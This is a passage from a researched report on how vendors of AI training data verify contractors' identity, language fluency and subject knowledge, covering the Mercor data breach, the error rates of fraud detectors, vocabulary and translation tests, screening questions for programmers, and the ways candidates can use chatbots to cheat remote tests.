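No regulator had ruled on the complaints by 3 November 2026, when Popular AI published its article, and noyb's announcement gave no date for a decision. According to the complaints, Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single authority takes the lead. The four authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same software. noyb wants them to investigate and consider fines.

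### The Mercor breach

A vendor that collects passports and videos of faces also has to keep them safe. Outlier's policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a contractor's last interaction, according to Popular AI. Deleting the images sooner would leave less to steal, but the vendor would then have nothing to compare a later selfie with.

In *Is Mercor Legit?*, Li reports that this risk became real at Mercor. In his account, attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, software that many AI companies use, in late March 2026. The code stole login credentials, which the attackers used to take about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. A class action on behalf of more than 40,000 contractors and customers followed on 1 April, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

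Li co-founded a recruitment firm that competes with Mercor, and his article advertises that firm, so his word alone is weak evidence. But he cites trade publications for how the attack worked and for Meta's pause, and he names a plaintiff and gives a filing date. Readers could easily check these details, which makes the break-in itself credible. His list of what was stolen is less reliable because it comes from court filings, which contain one side's allegations, and from the hackers' own listing, which they benefit from exaggerating. Mercor had not published a full account of the incident when Li wrote. The claim that thieves now hold three terabytes of contractors' faces and passports is plausible but unconfirmed.

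If it is true, the damage will last, because contractors can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Somebody else could also use a copied passport to try to register in their names.

### Shutting out the wrong people

Checks also wrongly reject some honest contractors. A client is likely to complain to the vendor about an impostor, but will never learn about a good physicist the vendor turned away.

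Excluding whole countries, as the Bulba Experts memos proposed, is the crudest error of this kind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 honest people and 400 spammers apply from an excluded country. The ban turns them all away. If 50 of the spammers then disguise their location and return, while the honest applicants give up, the group has gone from 60% honest to entirely dishonest, and the vendor's records now place them in Canada. Some of the Bulba spammers did come back this way.

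A ban can also push competent people into the black market. AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many Kenyans offered to work on Tudor's accounts because Remotasks had left Kenya, and its experienced workers, behind. The closure may not have been a measure against fraud, but it would affect the vendor's records as a ban would, because a Kenyan who loses his own account and rents an Italian one is recorded as Italian. Outlier also pays according to what is customary in each country, which gives people a reason to rent foreign accounts even where it still recruits. Paying the same rate everywhere would remove much of that incentive, at considerable expense to the vendor.

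Mistaken bans of individuals are harder to document. Outlier says in its screen-monitoring notice that automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. The statement to AlgorithmWatch did not include how many accounts Outlier suspends or restores. The closest evidence is the Pew survey's voter-list match, which mostly removed genuine people. Vendors use different checks that may be more accurate, but outsiders can't tell without published error rates.

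Even an accurate detector will lead a platform to suspend many innocent people if account sharing is rare. Suppose 500 of a platform's 10,000 accounts are shared, and the detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would correctly flag 400 accounts and wrongly flag 190, so almost a third of the suspended contractors would be innocent. If only 100 accounts were shared, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 198, and 71% of those suspended would be innocent. If the platform ran the detector every month and its mistakes were independent from month to month, about 22% of honest contractors would be falsely accused at least once in a year.

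Contractors who don't know why they lost an account can't easily contest the decision. According to the summary Hetzscholdt published, the workers behind the noyb complaints asked for their data partly to find out whether automated decisions had affected them. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes labellers who keep several accounts in case they lose one for breaking the rules. Someone who fears losing an account by mistake has the same reason to keep spares, but fraud detectors are designed to find spare accounts.

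A vendor could ask for a new face check, or have an employee review the evidence, before suspending anyone. This would clear the nurse who was staying with her parents in Bucharest. It would also clear an account owner who had rented out her login, as long as she could get to a camera in time.

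## How can language fluency be tested at a distance?

A vendor can be certain that a contractor is the nurse who registered without knowing how good her Spanish is. Because the vendor never meets her, it has to test her on her own computer, where she can use a translation program or a chatbot. If nobody at the vendor reads Spanish, it also has to find someone else to mark her answers.

### What a safety rater has to understand

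A fluent reader of Spanish can follow both answers about the four-year-old and still pick the wrong one, because the meaning of *constipado* depends on where the mother comes from. Dialects also differ in their words for sex and violence. *Coger* is an everyday verb for "take" in Spain and a vulgar one for having sex in Mexico. A rater from Madrid might miss a sexual threat in a message from Mexico City, and a message about taking a bus in Madrid might be flagged by a rater from Mexico City.

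*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project on how native a chatbot's answers sound, treats the Spanish of Spain and Mexico as separate varieties and seeks raters from the relevant region. It also separates Hindi in its own script from Hindi typed in Latin letters. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters on their phones, and someone who learned the language from textbooks may struggle to read it. People also change languages mid-sentence (code-switching), so a rater may need two languages to understand one threat.

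Slang dates quickly. A rater who left Mexico ten years ago may not know what teenagers there now call fentanyl. Slurs are difficult because some are also ordinary words, and members of a group may use a slur among themselves as a joke. Irony can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when someone comments "How kind, they can all come and live with you" under a news story about refugees.

Raters also need to know local law and custom. A joke about the king that is harmless in Britain can lead to prison in Thailand. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety dataset for Southeast Asian languages, has a "sensitive" label in addition to "safe" and "harmful". In one set of questions about local culture, 1,586 prompts have that label, compared with none in the general set. A rater who speaks perfect Thai but grew up in Los Angeles might not know which prompts to label sensitive.

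### "Native speaker" and the CEFR levels

Dataset builders often ask for native speakers, but the term describes how a person first learned a language, which may have little to do with how she uses it now. A woman who left Mexico at six is a native speaker of Spanish, but may never have read a medical leaflet in it. A retired judge in Seville, also a native speaker, may not recognise any slang for fentanyl. A nurse who grew up in Bucharest is not a native speaker, but after years on a Madrid ward she may know better than the judge how frightened parents describe a sick child.

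Researchers don't apply the term "native speaker" consistently either. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language technology papers describe the people who label their data, counts annotators as native if a paper says they are or reports an ethnicity that matches the language of the task. Under that rule, a German of Turkish descent who speaks no Turkish could count as a native speaker of it.

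The Council of Europe's Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) describes what people can do in a language at six levels. At A1 and A2, they can manage simple phrases and routine exchanges. At B1, they can cope with most everyday situations, and by B2 they can also follow the main ideas of a complex text. At C1 and C2, they can read long, demanding texts and recognise implied meaning. Since the danger in *quitarme de en medio* is implied, a rater of self-harm conversations probably needs to read at C1 or above.

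A C1 certificate is better evidence than a claim to be a native speaker, because somebody has tested its holder. But language exams concentrate on the standard language and don't ask candidates to interpret slurs. Most native speakers also have no reason to take these exams, so a vendor that insisted on certificates would lose many of its best candidates. It would do better to set a minimum CEFR level and then test candidates on real messages from the users' country.

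### Ways to check

The methods available to a vendor differ greatly in what they measure, and the cheap ones are mostly easy to cheat.

| Method | What it measures | Cost to the vendor | How easily AI defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the contractor says or believes | Almost nothing | A liar needs no AI |
| Location | Where the connection appears to come from | Very low | A liar needs only a VPN |
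| Vocabulary test | How many words the contractor recognises | Very low once the test exists | Very easily |
| Cloze test (filling gaps in a text) | Grammar, vocabulary and use of context | Low, but somebody has to write it | Very easily |
| Translation task | Understanding of one language and writing in another | Low to moderate, depending on who marks it | Easily in large languages |
| Recorded speech | Pronunciation and spoken fluency | A few minutes of a listener's time | Fairly easily, with a generated script or voice |
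| Live conversation | Understanding and speaking under time pressure | Perhaps half an hour of an examiner's time | With more difficulty |
| Review by a known speaker | Quality of the contractor's actual work | Moderate, and it recurs | Easily, unless the reviewer also asks questions |

Even honest people are poor judges of their own ability. *LexKO*, which describes a vocabulary test for learners of Korean, compared learners' scores with their self-ratings. The correlation was only 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the sample was small enough that the true figure could be zero. The test's correlation with a standard Korean examination was 0.42. Unlike applicants to a vendor, these learners had no job to gain by exaggerating.

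Researchers often use a worker's location in place of a language test. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) did so because workers can retake exams until they pass, and because many avoid jobs that require one. It accepted people with internet addresses in Canada, the United Kingdom or the United States, and told them that only native speakers should take part. *Visual Affect Around the World* (2015) relied on the language tests of a platform called CrowdFlower, but selected workers by country for Persian, Polish and Dutch, which had no test. The countries for Dutch included Belgium, where millions of people speak French, so location alone could not establish that a worker was fluent in Dutch.

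### Vocabulary tests

LexTALE, a vocabulary test for advanced learners of English, is free and takes about three and a half minutes, according to *LexCHI*, which describes a Chinese counterpart. The candidate sees 60 strings of letters and says whether each is an English word. Forty are real, such as *scornful* and *ablaze*, and 20 are invented, such as *mensible* and *pulsh*. (The examples come from *Assessing partial errors via analog gaming keyboards in response conflict tasks*, which reports a psychology experiment that used the test.) The score is the average of the percentage of real words accepted and the percentage of invented words rejected, so someone who answers yes to everything scores 50.

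By 2022 at least 551 studies had used LexTALE, many of them as a measure of general proficiency. Puig-Mayenco, Chaouch-Orozco and colleagues (2023), in *The LexTALE as a measure of L2 global proficiency*, evaluated this use by giving 288 Spanish and 266 Chinese speakers of English both LexTALE and a placement test. The placement test has 60 multiple-choice questions, takes 30 to 40 minutes and assigns a CEFR level. The correlation between the two tests was 0.26 for the Spanish speakers and 0.36 for the Chinese speakers, which means that one score accounted for about 7% and 13% of the variation in the other. LexTALE's creators had found correlations of 0.60 among Dutch speakers and about 0.30 among Koreans. For Chinese speakers at B1 and B2, the correlation was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance.

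The study left out beginners, and correlations tend to be lower when everyone tested is fairly good, so LexTALE may still be useful for identifying applicants who know hardly any English. It is much less useful for distinguishing a B2 reader from a C1 reader, which is the distinction that matters for conversations about self-harm.

*LexMAL*, a paper on a similar test for Malay, explains that most vocabulary tests measure how many words a person knows, not how well they know them. For example, a first-year learner of Spanish could recognise every word in *quitarme de en medio* without knowing that the phrase can refer to suicide.

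LexTALE is also very easy to cheat on. Every candidate sees the same items in the same order, and anyone can download them, so a contractor can learn without a chatbot that *pulsh*, for example, isn't a word.

### A hundred languages on Mechanical Turk

An early, large test of claimed language skills used translation. In *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Pavlick, Post and colleagues (2014) offered the site's workers paid tasks translating words from 100 languages into English, with up to 10,000 words per language. They also asked workers for their native languages and where they lived, and used IP addresses to check their locations.

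Each task paid workers 15 cents to translate ten words into English, each shown in a sentence from Wikipedia. Two of the ten were gold items, which are questions with known answers hidden among ordinary work. The researchers had collected these answers automatically by pairing the titles of Wikipedia articles on the same subject in English and the other language. If a worker's answer differed from the stored one, other workers judged whether the two English words meant the same thing. This let the researchers score Amharic translations without reading Amharic.

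In three and a half months, 5,281 workers completed 256,604 tasks. Pavlick and colleagues displayed the words as images so that workers couldn't paste them into a translation program, but anyone with a suitable keyboard could still type them in. So for languages that Google Translate covered, they compared the workers' answers with its translations and removed the 500 workers with the greatest overlap, all above 70%. Some of these workers may have been honest, since a good translator often chooses the same word as Google.

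The table shows the average accuracy of the remaining workers on the gold items for some of the languages, with the number of workers in brackets.

| Language | Workers in countries where people plausibly speak it | Workers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 86% (90) | 80% (42) |
| Arabic | 74% (60) | 60% (45) |
| Irish | 74% (54) | 71% (47) |
| Hindi | 63% (296) | 69% (7) |
| Russian | 15% (67) | 12% (27) |
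| Amharic | 14% (16) | 1% (99) |

The Amharic result is the clearest evidence that people took work they couldn't do. Ninety-nine workers outside the expected countries, 70 of them in India, accepted paid work translating from Amharic and got almost everything wrong. For Irish, the 47 workers outside the expected countries, 36 of them in India, did nearly as well overall as workers in Ireland, Britain and the United States. Pavlick and colleagues called this implausible and concluded that some people were still using online translation. Google Translate covered Irish at the time but not Amharic, which may explain the difference.

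These figures are average scores, so they don't show how many people lied about their skills. An average of 60% could mean that everyone knew six words in ten, or that six in ten people knew every word and the rest knew none. The Russian scores may also reflect a fault in the test. It is hard to believe that 67 people in places such as Russia, Moldova and the United States chose to translate Russian but could read so little of it. Errors in the stored translations would also produce low scores, and a researcher who didn't know Russian might not notice them.

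Pavlick and colleagues recommended limiting work to plausible countries, using gold items or a language test, and excluding people whose answers closely match machine translation. Checking for machine translation worked partly because Google Translate gave everyone the same answer. A chatbot can word its answer differently each time, so a simple comparison now catches less. For people who speak only one language, Pavlick and colleagues suggested cloze tests based on stories, or audio clips in which the worker has to identify the language. Cloze tests now work less well because language models learn by predicting missing or upcoming words.

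### The pronoun study

A more recent experiment tested self-described experts. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people whether the word *they* in Reddit comments referred to a group, people in general, or one particular person. Each participant judged 48 comments, and random guessing would have been about 33% accurate.

Hartmann recruited 41 native speakers of English on Prolific who listed "English language" among their skills, and 25 who did not. He also recruited seven non-native speakers, students in Zurich who had done well in linguistics classes. The self-described experts were right 68.5% of the time, the other native speakers 69.0%, and the students 80.8%.

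With only seven students, the gap could be luck. A difference this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the groups were equally good. Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped with *they*. The near tie between the two Prolific groups is more informative for a vendor, because it suggests that ticking "English language" barely predicted who would do well. Those who ticked it weren't necessarily lying, as Hartmann suspects that many didn't realise it was supposed to mean linguistics.

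He discarded 23 of the 41 self-described experts because of their scores, not because they had been exposed as impostors. He first removed participants who scored below chance on comments that required them to open the original discussion, then kept the more accurate half of those who remained. The same filter removed five of the seven students.

His cost comparison filters the self-described experts but not the students. The self-described experts cost $40.98 per 100 judgements, or $93.33 per 100 usable ones after he discarded the 23. His figure for the students, $68.75 per 100, includes all seven. If he counted only the two who passed the filter, the students would cost about $241 per 100 usable judgements (68.75 × 7 ÷ 2). The self-described experts also cost less per 100 correct judgements, at $59.82 against $85.13. The study is good evidence against relying on self-description, but it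 doesn't show that hiring local students saves money.

It also shows that an unsupervised written test is now of little use. The most accurate of the 73 participants, one of the students, scored 95.7%. The best AI model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 94.5%, while the participants who passed the filter averaged 78.5%. A contractor who pasted the questions into that model would have outscored all but one of the 73 participants, and a vendor that hired the top few scorers would have hired that contractor.

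### Listening to the candidate

Conversation is harder to fake. Whitehouse and colleagues gave their expert raters a 30-minute language interview with a specialist. If an examiner earns $50 an hour, interviewing 100 candidates costs $2,500, or $100 per successful candidate if only a quarter of them pass. That expense is much easier to justify for someone who will rate medical answers for six months than for someone who will work for an afternoon.

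In a live interview, a good examiner can show the nurse a message containing *quitarme de en medio*, ask what the writer might mean, then change one detail and ask again, which a form can't do. A candidate with a chatbot on a second screen can still read out its answers, but the delays and the change in her voice may give her away. Recorded answers are more convenient to assess because the examiner doesn't have to be awake at the same time as a candidate in Manila, but they also give the candidate time to read out something a chatbot wrote.

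Raters mostly read, however, so a speaking test doesn't measure quite the right skill. Someone who grew up speaking Tamil at home in London may chat easily with the examiner but be unable to read a paragraph of Tamil. The nurse from Bucharest may lose marks for her accent even though she understands every word on the page. An interview for this work should include written messages, preferably with the spelling mistakes left in.

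In the test closest to the job, a speaker whose ability the vendor has already confirmed reviews a sample of the contractor's ratings and her reasons for them. A reviewer who knows Mexican usage can spot a contractor who is reading Mexican messages as if they came from Spain. The reviewer won't be able to tell that a chatbot wrote the reasons if they are good, but a five-minute call about two or three of them would help detect this.

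### When nobody can mark the test

Some vendors will start without a confirmed speaker of a language. Suppose ten people apply to rate safety data in Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and nobody at the vendor knows it. The vendor could ask the applicants to grade one another's answers. But if seven of them are impostors who all use the same chatbot, they will give similar answers and outvote the three real speakers.

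The Amharic workers show how unreliable a majority vote can be. Of the 115 people who worked on Amharic, only 16 were in a country where people plausibly speak it. If a vendor had picked three of the 115 at random and accepted the majority's answer, the chance that at least two were in such a country would have been about 5%. Even those 16 averaged only 14% on the gold items.

Ready-made tests are scarce because each one takes expert work. *The BEST Dataset of Language Proficiency* required a Basque version of LexTALE, which was developed with three linguists by trying out a larger set of items and dropping those that did little to separate strong speakers from weak ones. A vendor would have more trouble finding three linguists for a language that, unlike Basque, has no universities or television channel. Even Meta, which used vendor raters for 47 language varieties in the MENLO project,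 hired its own expert raters for only 43.

AI is less useful for cheating on tests in languages such as Tigrinya, because it tends to be worse at them. But only someone who speaks the language can spot its mistakes. An automatic language detector can confirm that an answer is in Tigrinya, but not that it makes sense.

The vendor therefore needs an examiner whose competence it can confirm without relying on its own applicants, such as a court interpreter, a university lecturer or a journalist at a Tigrinya broadcaster. Hiring two who mark separately would be wise, because in a small community an examiner may be a candidate's cousin, or may fail people from the other side of a political conflict. Once the examiners have confirmed a few good speakers, those speakers can help test later applicants. The expense is hard to justify for a project that needs only 50 ratings, although a single impostor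 can do more damage when there are so few.

### How recent safety datasets chose their speakers

Published safety datasets vary widely in how rigorously they check language skills. *PolyGuard* (2025), which presents a tool for filtering harmful text in 17 languages, used Prolific to check its data in 16 of them. The researchers selected people whose profiles listed English and the target language and who had an approval rate of at least 90% on earlier work. They hired 191 people in 24 countries, and three people judged each item. The approval rate is some evidence of diligence, but the language filter relies on self-reported skills. In the search for programmers on the same site, a third of participants contradicted their own screening answers.

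SEA-SafeguardBench used a stronger check. Its 50 annotators were students at a leading university in Southeast Asia that requires an English test for admission. Between them they spoke seven regional languages, with 15 speakers of Thai and only three of Filipino. Each first labelled and translated ten samples. The researchers checked this work by hand and let only those who passed continue. They paid everyone for the trial, including those who failed, which gives honest people less reason to avoid it.

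Ten samples can expose someone who doesn't speak Burmese, but may miss someone who makes occasional mistakes. A student who gets one item in ten wrong has about a 35% chance of making no mistakes in ten (0.9¹⁰). The university's English requirement is evidence only of English ability, so the assessment of students' Burmese depended on the trial and on whoever checked it.

Native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil wrote 391 test cases designed to get past *LionGuard 2* (2025), a safety filter built for Singapore. For *Lost in Localization* (2025), which describes a Singaporean safety dataset, native speakers checked random samples to make sure harmful messages stayed harmful in translation. Writing a convincing insult in Tamil is a demanding test of fluency if another Tamil speaker reads the result.

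The XSafety dataset began with 2,800 questions and used machine translation to reach ten languages in total. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), professionals proofread the translations twice, and more than 99% of a random tenth of the data passed inspection. That is good evidence that the translations are accurate. But translating an English question about suicide doesn't produce the phrase a teenager in Seville would use, so a dataset can pass this inspection and still contain none of the slang that raters find hardest.

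MENLO's published procedure is more thorough than any of these, though MENLO isn't a safety dataset. The outside vendor checked raters' identity and location and required everyone to pass its own fluency certification, wherever they lived. Meta then compared their ratings with those of its expert raters. Both groups also had to pass practice tests with at least 80% accuracy or take more training. These tests used English examples, so they could show that a Swahili rater understood the instructions but not that she knew Swahili. The evidence for that was the vendor's certificate, whose reliability depends on who marked it.

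### What translators and moderators have to show

The translation industry has dealt with the same problem for longer. ISO 17100, an international standard for translation companies, requires translators to have a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time translation experience, or five years of such experience. A second qualified person must also compare each translation with the original. This second check provides much of the protection, because a degree can be out of date or in the wrong dialect, and a company can accept a forged one without verifying it.

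Applying that rule to safety data would roughly double the labour, and the second reader would have less to examine. Errors in a translation are visible in the text, but a rating may leave only a click on the left-hand answer, and a guesser can make the same click as a competent rater. Asking for a written reason gives the reviewer something to check, though the contractor could paste that from a chatbot too.

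Content moderators, who decide which posts to remove from social media, make judgements much closer to those of safety raters. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many moderators they have for each of the EU's official languages. The platforms must also describe the moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise, and give indicators of accuracy for each language.

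The law sets no minimum level and prescribes no test, so a platform can comply by reporting that it has very few Maltese-speaking moderators. It also leaves out languages that aren't official in the EU, such as Arabic, Turkish and Catalan, though millions of people in Europe use them. Even so, it gives outsiders figures they can compare from year to year. The reporting duty covers a platform's content moderators. Vendors that sell ratings for training chatbots have no equivalent duty, so Scale AI can advertise experts in over 65 languages without publishing how many it has in each or how it tested them.

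## How can subject knowledge be tested at a distance?

A contractor with perfect Spanish may still not know how much paracetamol a four-year-old can safely take. A vendor can check for that knowledge by looking at documents such as a nursing licence, asking the contractor to rate her own ability, setting a qualification test she must pass before joining a project, or giving her a work sample, which is a small piece of the real job. Most research on these methods concerns programmers or people doing simple online tasks, so a vendor that hires nurses has to reason partly by analogy.

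### Degrees, licences and past jobs

A nursing licence is fairly easy to check, because many countries have an official public register where the vendor can look up the nurse's name and registration number and see whether her licence is current. The vendor also has to compare the entry with her passport, since an impostor can copy a real nurse's details from the register. Degrees take longer to check, because the vendor usually has to contact the university. Past employers often confirm a job title and dates but say nothing about how well she did the job.

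A licence is evidence of years of training and supervised exams, which no ten-question quiz can match. But licences are broad, so a nurse with fifteen years in orthopaedics may hold the same one as a nurse who treats feverish children every day, and neither had to judge chatbot answers to get it.

There is little direct evidence that documents predict good ratings. In Hartmann's pronoun study, students who had done well in linguistics classes beat people who merely listed English as a skill, but there were only seven students. A record of paid work seems to be good evidence of basic programming knowledge. *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers* (Serafini, Otto and colleagues, 2024) tested programmers from the freelance site Upwork who had a customer satisfaction score of at least 90%, at least 100 billed hours and earnings of at least $1,000 in the past year.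 Across 28 timed questions, 26 of these freelancers averaged 76%, while 37 people who said they couldn't program averaged 17%.

### What people think they know

Honest candidates can be as wrong about their subject knowledge as about their language skills. *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing* (Gadiraju, 2017), a doctoral thesis on small paid online tasks, draws on research with colleagues which found that workers often misjudge their own competence and take on tasks that are beyond them, even though they want to keep their good reputations. Some apparent overconfidence is bad luck, though. A nurse who normally gets eight questions in ten right, and expects to, will look overconfident on a day when she gets five.

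Gadiraju and his colleagues chose workers based on both how well candidates performed and how accurately they judged their own performance. Compared with choosing on performance alone, this improved accuracy by more than 15% when workers judged the sentiment of a text and by nearly 6% when they checked images.

Asking candidates to estimate how many answers they got right suits safety work, where a rater who knows that she doesn't know the right dose for a child can skip the question or look it up. But it gives little protection against a candidate who copies her answers from a good chatbot, since she can estimate that she got nearly everything right.

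Self-assessment may be more useful once people have started work. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of research, describes a study of product reviews in which people produced better work when they had to assess it themselves afterwards. They also improved over time.

### Questions only a programmer should be able to answer

Researchers have tested screening questions most thoroughly on programmers. In *Designing and Evaluating Screening Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers*, Danilova and colleagues (2021) looked for questions that programmers find quick and easy but others find hard. Their reference group was 17 computer science students and 33 professional programmers.

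Two of the questions used a few lines of code that reverse a phrase. Participants had to identify the name of the function's parameter, the label for its input, in the first question and work out what the code would return in the second. All of the programmers got the first question right, compared with 13% of non-programmers. For the second, the figures were 94% and 7%.

The researchers then gave the best questions to 52 people who had said on the job site Clickworker that they could program. Of these, 42% did worse than the weakest programmer in the reference group. A few may have been careless or out of practice, but this is still a high failure rate on such basic questions.

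To see whether people could cheat on screening questions for programmers, researchers offered 47 non-programmers €2 for each correct answer and let them use any source. Searching Google was the main threat. *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022) describes a follow-up in which the researchers added countdowns, and a new group of 24 non-programmers failed to find the answers in time. It recommends six questions, with limits of between 30 seconds and three minutes.

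Using a professional recruiter doesn't necessarily remove the need to test subject knowledge. *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2026) mentions a study that used a professional recruitment service, in which 96 of 129 respondents failed programming tests. In another study, 260 people from a recruitment platform had passed an initial screening and said they knew Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript programs, but only 55 answered all seven test questions correctly. Some of the other 205 may still have been real programmers, because someone with a 94% chance of getting each question right has only a 65% chance of getting all seven right (0.94⁷).

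### What a chatbot does to the pass mark

Suppose a vendor gives candidates ten questions on children's medicines, each with four options, and requires seven correct answers. If *p* is a candidate's chance of getting any one question right, the chance of exactly *k* correct answers is C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from ten. The chance of passing is the sum of these chances for *k* from 7 to 10. Someone who guesses at random (*p* = 0.25) has a 0.35% chance of passing. Someone who copies from an AI that is right 90% of the time has a 98.7% chance.

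The table also includes a real nurse who knows 80% of the answers, and it shows what happens if the vendor raises the pass mark.

| Pass mark out of ten | Guesser | Real nurse, right 80% of the time | AI user, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35% | 87.9% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 67.8% | 93.0% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 37.6% | 73.6% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

Raising the pass mark excludes a larger share of nurses than of AI users. If equal numbers of each apply, nurses make up 47% of those who pass when the pass mark is seven correct answers, but only 23% when it is ten. Their share is even smaller if few applicants are real nurses.

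Short time limits no longer prevent cheating. Serafini and colleagues found that the version of ChatGPT available at the time answered all six of the recommended programming questions correctly, even without the multiple-choice options. They estimated that typing each question at an average speed, waiting for the reply and choosing an answer would take about 23 to 60 seconds, depending on the question. Every estimate fell within the time limit, though one did so by less than three seconds. The researchers calculated these times rather than observing people cheat, but they assumed that the cheat typed out every word, which is slower than necessary.

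The researchers therefore designed questions around pictures. Candidates saw a drawing of a programming concept for seven or fifteen seconds, then saw the question and had twelve seconds to answer. On the best six questions, between 92% and 96% of programmers working without ChatGPT answered correctly, compared with between 18% and 33% of the 33 non-programmers whom the researchers had asked to use it. Most of the non-programmers gave up on ChatGPT after a few questions because they couldn't paste the pictures into it and ran out of time.

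Serafini and colleagues calculated that requiring five correct answers out of six would admit 94.8% of programmers and exclude 99.5% of non-programmers. The second figure is probably too high, because the calculation gives every non-programmer the same average chance of getting any question right. Six of the 33 non-programmers got more than half of all 28 questions right, perhaps because they could program after all. People like them would pass much more often than the average suggests.

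ChatGPT also gained the ability to read images before the paper appeared. The researchers argued that taking a screenshot, uploading it and waiting for a reply would still take too long. That argument is weak now, because a candidate with an AI agent that can see the screen doesn't need to upload anything. Ryan and colleagues describe an AI tool that completes entire surveys, solves puzzles and imitates people with different backgrounds.

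Questions that AI gets wrong don't stay useful for long, either. ChatGPT used to be bad at spelling words backwards, and when Serafini and colleagues asked it to reverse "scissors", it succeeded only one time in ten. In July 2025 Ryan and colleagues gave five free AI models the code that reverses a phrase. Three produced the right answer, "muspi merol", and the other two came close enough for a candidate to pick the right answer from a list. All five models answered the other five recommended questions correctly. They all failed on a short Node.js program, but the researchers got the answer by pasting it into a free website that runs code. Models have improved considerably since then.

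### Real programmers who failed

Screening questions also exclude some genuine respondents. In a survey of software developers, Ryan and colleagues excluded 86 of the 1,048 people who said they coded regularly, for failing at least one of four questions, two on coding and two that checked attention. When the three researchers later reviewed those 86 people's full answers, all three agreed that 40 seemed genuine, and at least two accepted 74 (86%). They had no independent proof of who these people were, but the respondents were unpaid and so had little reason to pretend.

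Some of the rejected developers worked in Python or SQL, but the test used code in the style of C, another language. A medical test could go wrong in the same way if it asked about acetaminophen, the American name for paracetamol. A nurse in Madrid might hesitate over the word even though she gives children the drug every day.

### Supervision, leaks and follow-up calls

A vendor can watch candidates through their webcams during the test and ask them to share their screens, but candidates can still look up answers on a phone just outside the camera's view. A test centre is much more secure because its staff can collect phones and check passports, which would expose the nurse's brother if he came in her place. The fee and journey are reasonable for months of medical work, but would deter most people from a weekend project. However strict the supervision, a pass shows only what the nurse can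 do without help, and she may still get help when she works at home.

Supervising a test doesn't stop candidates from passing on the questions afterwards, and a large question bank doesn't delay this for long. Suppose the vendor draws ten questions at random from a bank of 200 for each candidate, and twenty candidates share what they saw. Together they will have seen about 64% of the bank. A newcomer who memorises their answers and guesses the rest has about a 73% chance of getting at least seven right.

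Changing the details of a question makes it harder to pass with a memorised answer. At 15 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram, a 16-kilogram child needs 240 milligrams and a 12-kilogram child needs 180, so someone who has memorised "240" will fail when the weight changes. A chatbot can do the sum, though, so this works only under supervision.

Retakes make it easier to pass by guessing. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), a study of finding errors in software, used four different tests with five questions each and required three correct answers to pass. Workers could take each test once, so they had up to four chances. If the questions had four options, a guesser would have had about a 10% chance of passing any one test, but about a 35% chance of passing at least one of the four.

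An oral follow-up is the most promising check. After the written test, an examiner calls the nurse and asks why she chose the lower dose and what she would do if the child also had liver disease. The cases that Ryan and colleagues collected suggest that this catches people whom written checks miss. In one study, researchers interviewed eight people who had passed screening tests on a recruitment platform and had to disregard six of the interviews. In another study, outside the software field, video calls showed that eight people who had passed earlier checks were ineligible. The numbers are small, and neither study tested raters.

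A third study got better results with harder written tasks. Researchers offering paid interviews asked candidates to write short programs and describe problems from their work, and warned that they would check for AI. They judged 99.5% of the responses valid, and the twelve people they interviewed seemed professional and experienced. The prospect of an interview may have deterred people who knew they couldn't bluff in conversation.

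### Interviews by an AI

Human examiners are expensive, so Mercor uses an AI for its 20-minute video interviews. Contrary Research says the AI reads the candidate's résumé and asks follow-up questions about her answers. It assesses her reasoning and communication as well as her expertise. Some roles also require a written exercise that is closer to the real work, in which she evaluates AI answers against a rubric.

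凤凰网's Chinese feature article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes the interview from a candidate's side. Katya, a former journalist who had moved into marketing, closed the page the first time because it looked like a scam. Weeks later, still out of work, she talked to a male voice called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé.

The best evidence for AI interviews comes from another industry. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an AI or a human interviewer. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and the people hired were more likely to still be in the job after a month. An AI can therefore draw out information that helps recruiters choose. But staying in a call centre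 job for a month doesn't show that someone can recognise a dangerous dose, and the experiment didn't test whether an AI could make the hiring decisions itself.

Passing Mercor's AI interview may not prove expertise. Candidates can read out answers from a second AI, and may find an AI interviewer easier to fool than a suspicious colleague. They can also retake the interview up to three times. If an unqualified candidate has a 20% chance of passing each time, and any pass counts, she has a 59% chance of passing within four attempts.

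Because Mercor reuses results for similar roles, one mistaken pass can let a candidate into several projects. People may also end up doing work that the interview didn't cover. Katya answered an advert for copywriting, but her second project involved judging chatbot conversations with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

Mercor could answer much of this question by comparing candidates' interview scores with the marks that known experts later give the candidates' work. Clients should ask for that comparison before they pay extra for "vetted" experts.

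### Testing people on the work itself

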